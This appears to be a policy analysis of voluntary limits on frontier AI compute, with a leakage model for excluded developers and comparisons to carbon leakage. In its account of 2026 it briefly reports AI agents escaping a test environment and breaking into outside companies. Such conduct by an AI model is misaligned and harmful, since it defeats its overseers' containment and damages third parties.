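# Voluntary Limits on Frontier AI Compute and Supply from Non-Signatory Providers

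## Compute suppliers and the voluntary limits proposed for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the work takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. A voluntary limit is a cap or slowdown that these developers agree to without being legally required to. Companies that sell compute can support such a limit by signing a supply agreement, in which they commit to refuse or restrict supply to developers who do not comply with the limit. Cloud companies and chip makers that do not sign can still supply anyone, including developers the signatories turn away. If they do, those developers get compute that the agreement was meant to withhold, which is called leakage.

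In 2026, the heads of several frontier companies said publicly that AI development should slow down, and one of them delayed a training run. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a supply agreement to go with these statements. Any analysis of leakage from such an agreement therefore has to rely on the industry's structure and comparable cases.

### From lithography machines to training runs

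Training a model means running data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers until its output improves. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition, so engineers measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A critic of Anthropic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts current frontier training runs at about 10^27 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If a large run achieves 40% of that, one chip would need about 79,000 years, and finishing in 100 days would take about 290,000 chips. Newer chips are several times faster, so a developer would need fewer of them, but still far more than a company could assemble without a large supplier noticing.

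*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is an unusually good point at which to govern AI. Data, algorithms and finished models are files that are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can keep them from a buyer, and both can count them. A cluster of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it sits in a large data centre and draws a lot of electricity. The paper's last reason is that very few firms control several of the steps in making the chips.

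The supply chain begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Foundries buy these machines and make chips that other firms design. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design and sell graphics processing units (GPUs), Google develops its own tensor processing units (TPUs) with Broadcom, and Amazon has Trainium. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent them to AI developers. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are smaller, and their main business is renting out AI chips.

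Each step down the supply chain has more firms, which makes a supply agreement harder to assemble. At the top, one lithography company and a foundry or two would be enough, but their refusal to supply would affect only future chips, and existing chips would keep running. A cloud company can cut off a customer much sooner, but there are dozens of cloud companies, and the customer needs only some of them.

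Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, buys compute from many suppliers. It had to describe its contracts to investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026, and the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* compiles them from the filing.

| Supplier | Kind of firm | Chips | Stated amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
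| Broadcom | Chip designer | Google TPUs | About $161.2 billion in rent | On default only |
| SpaceX | Model developer and cloud company | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Model developer, chip designer and cloud company | Google TPUs | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | After an uncured breach by Google |
| Amazon | Cloud company and chip designer | Trainium and others | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | After an uncured breach by Amazon |
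| Microsoft | Cloud company | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | After an uncured breach, or for undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Neocloud | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 | After a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | Neocloud | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 | After a breach or missed milestones; most of it also if Lambda fails to secure its site |
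| AMD | Chip designer | AMD GPUs | Over $20 billion at full initial capacity | After an uncured breach by AMD |

The amounts include minimums, maximums and estimates, so their sum of about $657 billion is only approximate. Tom's Hardware gets around $800 billion by adding further TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031.

Two of these suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Google builds the Gemini models, designs the TPUs that train them and rents TPUs to other developers. SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models, and rents chips to Anthropic. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, and then part of Colossus 2. The deal gave it over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs for $1.25 billion a month. By the time of Anthropic's own filing, the price had risen to about $3.1 billion a month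 at full delivery.

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described this as offering "AI compute as a service" and said that talks with other companies were under way. SpaceX told its investors to expect more such contracts and said it also had enough capacity for its own models, IBTimes UK reported in *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*. From early 2027, either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore deprive a competitor of a very large cluster within three months, or offer the same cluster to a developer that other providers had refused. A limit on rivals' compute would help SpaceX's own models compete but reduce its rental income.

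### What leakage is, and three forms of agreement

The leakage rate is the share of compute withheld or given up under an agreement that is replaced by use outside it. If signatory providers refuse a developer 100,000 chips and it rents 40,000 equivalent chips from a company that has not signed, the rate is 40%. Sastry and colleagues count diversion, evasion and circumvention among the general risks of governing AI through compute. A voluntary agreement has a further weakness because a provider that never signed breaks no rule by supplying the compute.

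What can leak depends on who has promised what, and the proposals take three forms.

Developers could cap their own compute by agreeing that no training run will exceed a certain number of operations, or that none of them will hold more than a certain number of chips. Similar numbers are already disputed as thresholds for legal duties, where much less is at stake. The critic in Hot Air complains that Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10^25 FLOP, when California and New York use 10^26 and actual frontier runs are a hundred times larger than Anthropic's figure. Leakage under a cap begins with the chips that developers give up. Anthropic told investors that its customers want more than its available compute can serve, and if other developers are in the same position, somebody will take those chips.

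Developers can also keep their chips and move them from research to serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate this with a company whose capabilities research falls from 66% of its compute to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. The company would log every workload, classify each by whether it advances capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen consider the basic version too easy to cheat and estimate that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, favour a similar shift, away from the riskiest research and towards safety work and wider use of existing AI, once automated research passes a danger threshold. At least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half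 of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, so there is compute to move. Because the developer keeps its chips, the shift does not free any for rivals. Dean and Larsen worry, however, that a company could do research on outside compute and leave it out of the log. A commitment of this kind can set a minimum share of compute for approved uses.

Finally, suppliers can refuse to serve developers who break the limit. This is the supply agreement proper, and the only one of the three that puts pressure on a developer who has promised nothing. It is also the most easily undermined by non-signatory providers, because the refused developer still wants chips and can pay for them. Nvidia may already have something like the necessary control. In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had told some cloud companies in its "AI Compute Partnership", under which it guarantees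 them revenue, to rent only to customers it approved. The Journal also reported that Nvidia had put deals on hold, which Nvidia denied, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. These were one supplier's commercial terms and had nothing to do with pacing AI. But if the report is right, a chip designer can at least try to decide who uses its chips after a cloud company has installed them, and some of the cloud companies resented the attempt.

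### The record of 2026

Until the summer of 2026, most calls to slow AI down came from outside the industry. On June 4, Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Axios described what followed as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all developers slow down, but any developer that slows down alone loses ground.

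#### The staff letter of July 28

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signers soon passed 1,200. As The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

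The letter is not binding. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies, but most signers cannot commit their employers to anything. The clearest example is Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day its chief scientist signed. The letter also does not specify what the tools would be, so a compute limit would fit the request, as would many other measures. It gives cloud companies and chip makers no role.

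Two of the objections that The Next Web collected apply directly to voluntary limits. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the chief executives who signed that "they could just stop". That is true, but the letter's answer is that competition puts any company that stops alone at a disadvantage. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. This is harder to answer because it is the leakage problem at the level of countries, which a promise among American companies does not address.

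#### Amodei's essay of September 12

Amodei (2026) went further in the autumn with *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. This would not require halting training.

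The essay sets out three steps. The first, "embedded evaluators", is for each frontier company to give a third-party team ongoing, employee-like access so that the team can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The second, "democratic coordination", is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third, "global coordination", is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

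Amodei alone signed the call, and the only part that binds Anthropic is the one on evaluators, to which the company committed unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined the call the same day, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight. Neither the call nor their support for it amounted to an agreement. Amodei conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government help. Holland & Knight identifies antitrust law as the main difficulty, because it can treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output.

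Because laws take time, Dario Amodei wrote that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" in the meantime. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes the passage. He thought regulation was more effective because it reaches companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative quotes that phrase in *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* and accuses him of protecting incumbents. His point about unwilling companies is valid whatever his motive, and it applies to cloud companies as much as to developers.

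The steps Amodei lists include no figure for compute and no task for the companies that supply it. In discussing China, he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, but those are legal controls on foreign buyers. The evaluators would be the useful part for a voluntary domestic compute limit. With an employee's access, they could see how a company uses its chips, but not what a developer outside the scheme rents from a neocloud.

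#### The White House Accord of September 29

The first document that several companies signed resulted from a White House lunch. President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Trump had told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. Republic World, in *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, lists the six executives: Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Anthropic's Amodei.

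Each company commits itself to four layers of controls:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they uncover.

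None of the four layers contains a compute limit or a supply clause. A company could double its training compute every month and still comply in full. Nvidia, whose chips run in most of the clouds in the table above, signed without agreeing to ask who its customers are or to refuse any of them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times notes in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It also appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard points out in *US AI accord*, so each company chooses who examines it and how. The signers agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and accepted that laws might follow. Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility"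 for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The missing signatures matter more for supply than for safety testing. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's chief executive Lisa Su attended the meeting but did not sign. The Accord therefore leaves out the world's two largest cloud companies and Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Nobody signed for Oracle, CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale or Lambda either. Of the eight suppliers in Anthropic's filing, only Google and SpaceX (through xAI) have a signature on the Accord, and they account for a little over a third of the contract value in the table.

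If the same six companies added a supply clause now, Nvidia could refuse new chips to clouds that served an excluded developer. This would be a serious threat to Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda, which supply Anthropic with Nvidia hardware. It would matter less to Amazon, which can offer Trainium, and less still to AMD. Chips already in non-signatories' data centres would keep working.

The government that sponsored the Accord is also pressing for more compute. The Straits Times reported in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) that at the same event Trump repeated his support for a rapid expansion of data centres. No supply agreement among compute providers has become public in the two months since.

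#### Anthropic's training delay, announced on November 30

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposes five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build later ones.

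Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of pacing, prefers limits on model capabilities to caps on compute. According to Hot Air's account, which is detailed but hostile to him, he wants a qualified public agency to set capability thresholds and safety requirements, and to block the training or use of any model that crosses the threshold without meeting the requirements. He has also written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that the blogger thezvi quotes with approval.

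The same essay describes steps Anthropic has taken without waiting for a law. The company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It is using the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a finished model. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Freedom Bunker, in *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), adds that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the work is not good enough by January. The company has also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research on more capable successors, though safety work may go ahead.

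All of this binds only Anthropic, and only for as long as it chooses. Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is ready. The objection is fair as far as the public is concerned. Embedded evaluators could in principle settle it, but thezvi doubts that either Anthropic or OpenAI has given them the full access of an employee. There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic already told investors in its October filing that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

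The delay also does not reduce the compute Anthropic holds. Its contracts with Google and Amazon require it to pay a minimum regardless of use, so it has a strong incentive to keep those chips busy with customers, safety work or other research until January. A six-week delay therefore frees little or no compute for competitors to rent. By contrast, a developer that accepted a lasting cap would sign smaller contracts when its current ones expired, and its suppliers would look for other customers.

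## How withheld compute reaches excluded buyers

Leakage can occur when a cap on developers leaves suppliers with chips to rent out, or when suppliers refuse a developer that still has money to spend on chips. These two mechanisms fail under different conditions.

### The routes

The simplest option for an excluded buyer is to rent openly from a provider that has not signed. The provider can supply the capacity from idle chips, a new data centre, or chips that currently serve someone else. Idle chips are sometimes very hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared looking for GPUs to rent in early 2026 to trying to book seats on the last flight out. By late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

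An excluded buyer can also go through an intermediary, a permitted company that rents chips from a signatory and sublets them. The signatory may be acting in good faith, because its own customer is permitted. Compute is easy to sublet because the user connects to the chips over a network. Companies already sublet it for ordinary business reasons. Nvidia committed about $13 billion to renting its own chips back from Amazon and other large clouds, then resold some of the capacity to customers such as the drug maker Amgen, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research*. Stability AI, which makes image generators, once discussed subleasing servers it had leased from Amazon, The Information reports. If the intermediary is an affiliate of the excluded developer, such as a subsidiary or parent company, the developer doesn't need to find an unrelated company willing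 to help. The intermediary can also be in a third country, a route that matters a great deal under export controls.

Chips can also reach excluded buyers through resale. A chip maker's promise most naturally covers the first sale, and the owner can later sell the servers to someone else. Old chips are still worth buying. By autumn 2026, even six-year-old A100 GPUs cost more to rent than they had in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. A signatory cloud that sells its older GPUs when it replaces them may therefore end up supplying an excluded developer through an intermediate buyer. Resale is slower than renting, because someone has to remove the servers, ship them and install them in a building with enough power and cooling.

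A developer with enough money can buy new chips and build its own data centre. Cloud companies cannot block this, so the option stays open unless chip makers or foundries also sign. Anthropic has a $50 billion investment with the data-centre company Fluidstack alongside its rental contracts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. But large data centres can take years to build, and electricity, land, transformers and GPUs are all in short supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Building could therefore defeat an agreement that lasts five years, but would do little to defeat one that lasts six months.

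Finally, a signatory can release capacity that somebody else takes up, which requires no evasion. The developer that ends up with the chips may not know that an agreement made them available, because it sees only a lower price or a shorter queue.

### What happens when developers give up chips

Suppose some developers sign a cap and together reduce their compute use by C. Before the cut, total use is Q, and outsiders account for a share s of it. Outsiders are everyone who has not signed, including banks and universities as well as rival developers.

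The chips that the signatories give up push the rental price down by a small fraction p. Outsiders then rent more and suppliers provide less. How strongly each group responds depends on its elasticity:

- e is the percentage by which outsiders' use rises when the price falls by 1%;
- σ (sigma) is the percentage by which supply shrinks when the price falls by 1%.

Outsiders' use therefore rises by s × Q × e × p, and supply shrinks by Q × σ × p. The market settles when these two changes together account for all the compute that the signatories gave up:

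C = Q × p × (σ + se)

The leakage rate L is the outsiders' extra use divided by the cut. Q and p cancel out, which leaves:

**L = se / (σ + se)**

Suppose outsiders use 70 units in a market of 100, so s = 0.7, their demand elasticity e is 1, and the signatories give up 6 units. If the supply elasticity σ is 0.5, the price falls by 5%, outsiders take another 3.5 units and suppliers withdraw 2.5. The leakage rate is 3.5/6, or 58%. If supply is fixed, the price falls by nearly 9%, outsiders take all 6 units and leakage is 100%. If σ = 2, suppliers withdraw most of the surplus and leakage is 26%.

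The following rates all assume e = 1:

| Outsiders' share of use | Supply fixed (σ = 0) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 38% | 13% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 100% | 58% | 26% |
| 90% | 100% | 64% | 31% |

These values are illustrations and not estimates of the real elasticities. They do show something that is easy to miss. When supply is fixed, recruiting more developers does not lower the leakage rate. The remaining outsiders still take every chip, only at a lower price. Wider membership reduces the rate only if suppliers respond to weaker demand by providing less. (With very few outsiders, the price might have to fall so far that owners would switch chips off, and supply would no longer be fixed.)

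Much therefore depends on how long supply stays fixed. It is nearly fixed for the first few months, because the chips already exist and their owners would rather rent them cheaply than leave them idle. Over several years, cloud companies can order fewer chips, and σ should rise. But a shortage at the foundries could delay this. Maruccia reports in *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom* that TSMC turned down requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for more production, and that its chief executive put capacity for the most advanced chips at about a third of demand. When demand exceeds capacity by that much, a cancelled order goes to the next customer, so production doesn't fall and the price may not either. The 100% column could then apply for as long as the shortage lasts.

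The formula's most important assumption is that signatories give up the chips. If they keep half for other work, such as serving customers, only half of the reduction reaches the market, and leakage as a share of the whole reduction is halved. The formula also treats compute as one product with one price and ignores long contracts that stop chips from changing hands.

It also assumes that outsiders change their plans only in response to price. But a rival might see the leaders slow down and borrow heavily to catch up, which could push leakage above 100%. Or investors might take the cap as a sign that strict laws are coming and lend less to everyone, which could lower leakage.

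The leakage rate L counts 1,000 leaked chips the same whether a hospital group or a frontier developer rents them. If excluded frontier developers make up a tenth of outside use and respond to price like other buyers, they get a tenth of the leaked compute. They probably respond more strongly, since compute limits their growth, but L still overstates how much reaches them.

### Anthropic's returned chips

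A recent commercial dispute gives some idea of how released chips return to the market. In late November 2026, SemiAnalysis told clients in a note that Anthropic would probably not renew its lease from SpaceX on about 50,000 H200s, which are older Nvidia GPUs, for commercial reasons rather than because of a safety agreement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the details and a passage about the note from The Information's *AI Stocks' Big Worry*. SpaceX was offering the chips to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53 recorded by Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals. At that price, the cluster would earn $6 million a day, all of which SpaceX would lose if the chips stood idle.

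Accounts differ on whether Anthropic's decision not to renew its compute rental from SpaceX was final. Sen writes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Anthropic declined to renew, but IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* cites SemiAnalysis as saying only that it might not. The Chinese article also reports that Anthropic executives had told analysts the arrangement would not run past the second quarter of 2027. Musk disagreed, saying that Anthropic would very likely keep renting and might want another 10 gigawatts. Anthropic has been adding newer chips elsewhere, so its total compute use probably did not fall.

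SpaceX cut the price and looked for another tenant, as the formula predicts for a supplier with spare chips. None of the reports mentions any limit on how that tenant could use the chips.

The 23% discount, however, is a poor measure of the price effect. JPMorgan, as quoted by Parekh, estimated that suppliers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026, so 50,000 chips are about 0.3% of one year's shipments. With fixed supply, s = 0.7 and e = 1, the formula gives a price fall of less than half a percent, and even less if the market includes chips from earlier years. Most of the discount must have had other causes. The $5 was for delivery in 2027, when many newer chips will compete with the H200. New US rules on Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia were also expected to send more capacity to American renters.

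GPU rents already swing widely. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026) reports that the hourly price of a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, fell from $6.11 to $4.22 in the three weeks to June 21. Asianet Newsable reported that H200 rents had risen 160% between January and the autumn. The effect of leakage would be small compared with these swings, so it would be hard to measure from rental prices alone.

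### What happens when suppliers refuse a buyer

A supply agreement changes neither demand nor the market's total capacity. Most non-signatory capacity already has tenants, but an excluded buyer can still get compute when some of those tenants move to the capacity that signatories have withheld, which frees their old capacity for the buyer.

In a hypothetical market of 100 units of compute, all rented, signatories hold 85 and non-signatories 15. After signing the agreement, the signatories end their contracts with a developer that rents 5 units from them. The excluded developer then offers non-signatories slightly more than their present tenants pay. Tenants with 5 units between them decline to match the offer and move to the signatories, filling the 5 empty units. Signatories still rent out 85 units and non-signatories 15, and every customer has as much compute as it started with. The leakage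 rate is 100%, although no signatory has broken its promise and nobody has made extra chips.

If the non-signatories hold only 3 units, the excluded buyer can get at most 3 of the 5 units it wants, even if all their tenants move out. The leakage rate therefore cannot exceed 60%. In general, the highest possible rate is the non-signatories' capacity divided by the compute withheld, capped at 100%.

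This makes coverage a misleading measure of success. An agreement that covers 90% of the market still leaves out 10%, which is twice what this buyer needs. Coverage has to pass 95% before the buyer is certain to fall short. The threshold is lower if the agreement excludes more demand. If the excluded buyers want 20 units in total and only 15 are outside the agreement, those 15 can replace at most three quarters of what the buyers lost.

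### What limits the price premium

The excluded buyer has to pay enough to make other tenants leave, and that amount depends mainly on their moving costs. A tenant may have to copy its data, adapt its software to different chips and pay to leave a contract early. If moving costs a tenant 10% of its rent, a non-signatory can charge about 10% more before the tenant leaves. The premium should settle near the moving costs of the most mobile tenants, less any discount that signatories offer to fill their unused capacity. Non-signatories cannot charge much more than this as long as they have more capacity than excluded buyers want, because they have to compete with one another.

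Moving costs do seem considerable. TrendForce, summarising a Financial Times report, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their GPU rates largely unchanged in 2025 while rental prices elsewhere fell. If customers moved freely, the large clouds would have had to cut their prices too. Moving costs slow reshuffling, especially if the signatories are the expensive clouds, because tenants of a cheap neocloud would need a good reason to switch to them. But signatories with empty data centres can attract those tenants by lowering their rates.

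Once excluded buyers want more compute than non-signatories have, they bid against one another, and the premium is limited only by what the compute is worth to them. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic can earn over $100 billion a year per gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 chips by selling access to their models. Renting that gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year at $3 per GPU-hour. A leading developer could pay several times the ordinary rent and still make money, so a high price would mostly deter developers with fewer customers or less patient investors.

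### Why large clusters are harder to replace

The 100-unit example treats all compute as interchangeable, which is badly wrong for training. Chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves them waiting. Fifty providers with 1,000 chips each cannot easily do the job of one 50,000-chip cluster. An excluded buyer who needs a single 5-unit cluster may find nothing suitable among 15 units of scattered capacity. Reshuffling is also harder to arrange, because a whole cluster has to become free at about the same time.

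Rental prices in late 2026 also support this. According to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, Musk said that prices were rising significantly for large blocks of GPUs with good networking, and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000, where network speed matters less. He rents out large blocks, so he has an interest in saying this. But SemiAnalysis also describes large-scale compute that is available soon as remarkably scarce, with prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, about four times its figure for ordinary rentals.

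Connecting existing data centres is a difficult workaround, even for a single owner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX ran into network delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. Tom's Hardware also reports that the mix of GPU types inside Colossus 1 made it a poor fit for training Grok. Anthropic could still use it for inference, or running finished models for customers.

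Scattered chips can still help a developer train if it already owns a large cluster. In December, Musk asked cloud companies for GB300 chips to run Grok inference, so that SpaceX could devote all the unrented part of Colossus 2 to training. SpaceX is not an excluded buyer, but an excluded buyer could do the same by renting small blocks from many non-signatories to serve its customers and using its own cluster for training. An agreement that restricted only the rental of large clusters would not prevent this, because the developer would never rent a large cluster. A developer without a large cluster of its own would find it much harder to use scattered chips for training.

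### Lessons from carbon limits

Economists have studied both kinds of leakage for years in climate policy. In an emissions trading system, a government caps the total emissions of certain companies and lets them trade permits. Carbon leakage occurs when the cap causes emissions to rise somewhere else.

The developer-side cut corresponds to the energy-price channel of carbon leakage. Companies under an emissions cap buy less coal, oil and gas, which lowers world prices, and companies elsewhere burn more. Carbon can also leak in other ways, such as when factories under the cap lose sales to foreign competitors. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collected modelled leakage rates from 25 studies that cover these channels in various combinations. The rates range from −8% to 90% and average 27%. A negative rate means the policy also reduced emissions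 elsewhere, for instance because clean technology spread. When a system covers another ten percentage points of the world's emissions, the modelled rate falls by about 4.7 percentage points. The compute formula also gives a lower rate as coverage grows, when supply can respond.

Carbon leakage rates estimated from observed trade are mostly lower. The OECD working paper *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* finds a median of about 3% and an average of 14% across 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, estimates a rate of around 13% for steel and cement.

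There is little reason to expect equally low rates for compute. Much of the evidence comes from the European system, where governments gave vulnerable industries free permits, so many firms had little reason to shift production. Chen and colleagues also found clear evidence that companies move investment away from regions with a cap, although the effect on international trade was not statistically significant. For compute, the equivalent would be new data centres built outside the agreement, which would not show in the first year's figures.

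Electricity is a better comparison for a supply agreement, because the problem there is reshuffling. *Local Solutions to Global Problems* (Bushnell, Peterman and Wolfram, 2007) warned that buyers could defeat rules on what they consume by "a simple reshuffling of who is buying from whom". In 2008, California imported about a third of its electricity, and these imports caused half of the emissions from its power supply. Since 2013, the state has applied such a rule by requiring importers to hold permits for the emissions of the power they bring in. An importer can comply by swapping a contract with a coal plant for one with a hydroelectric dam, while the dam's former customers in other states take the coal power. California's recorded emissions fall, but both plants run as before. *Leakage in California's Carbon Market* (Cullenward, 2014) describes this swap, which the state calls resource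 shuffling.

Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins (2013), in *Downstream regulation of CO2 emissions in California's electricity sector*, compare such regulation to a consumer boycott, which has no effect on sales if enough other customers don't care about the cause. A compute supply agreement is a boycott by sellers, and it fails similarly if enough permitted customers don't care which cloud they use. Bushnell and his co-authors also point out that prices don't change when sales are completely reshuffled among buyers, so a stable rental price would not be evidence that a supply agreement was working.

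The same paper describes a trick much like renting through an intermediary. An importer sells its coal power to another trader and buys back an equal amount. The power it buys back has no recorded origin, so the importer can report the default emissions figure, which is set at the level of a fairly clean gas plant. If importers had done this with all the coal power that California knowingly imported in 2009, the state would have recorded an emissions cut of about 10 million tonnes that never took place.

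Estimates of California's leakage vary enormously:

- Caron, Rausch and Winchester (2015) modelled a rate of 45% if the programme ignored imported power, and 9% if it covered imports and the ban on shuffling worked.
- Lo Prete, Tyagi and Xu (2022), in *California's cap-and-trade program and emission leakage in the Western Interconnection*, modelled the programme closer to how it really operated and got 96% for 2013 and 83% for 2016. They then made a separate statistical estimate from the output of actual power plants, which could only narrow the rate to between 41% and 218% for 2013, and between 17% and 177% for 2016.
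- The state regulator, CARB, denies that shuffling has happened at all. CARB's *Review of Potential for Resource Shuffling in the Electricity Sector* points to falling emissions across the western grid and to the closure of two thirds of the coal capacity that once had contracts with California.

The falling regional emissions that CARB cites do not rule out shuffling, because coal plants also close when they are old or when gas is cheap. The statistical ranges are too wide to settle the question. Electricity is easier to reshuffle than compute because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, so a compute supply agreement might leak less than the higher estimates suggest.

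The gap between 9% and 96% depends largely on whether a ban on reshuffling works, and California's ban started badly. The state required company officers to swear, under penalty of perjury, that they had not taken part in resource shuffling, but it did not define the term clearly. A federal energy commissioner objected that this was creating great uncertainty among power sellers. CARB suspended enforcement for at least 18 months and later listed 13 practices that would not count as violations. Compute providers would find a ban even harder to write. Capacity opens up for the excluded buyer when a permitted customer moves from a non-signatory to a signatory, and the signatory sees only a new customer.

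## How much compute lies outside an agreement and what it can train

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and models, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the frontier developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The labs inside Google and Meta probably bring the total to a little under half. The rest goes to recommender systems, smaller developers, video and biology models, and many other uses.

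Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's rating is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of chips that are weak in either. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but it is less clear how many were running, because installation takes weeks or months. About 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

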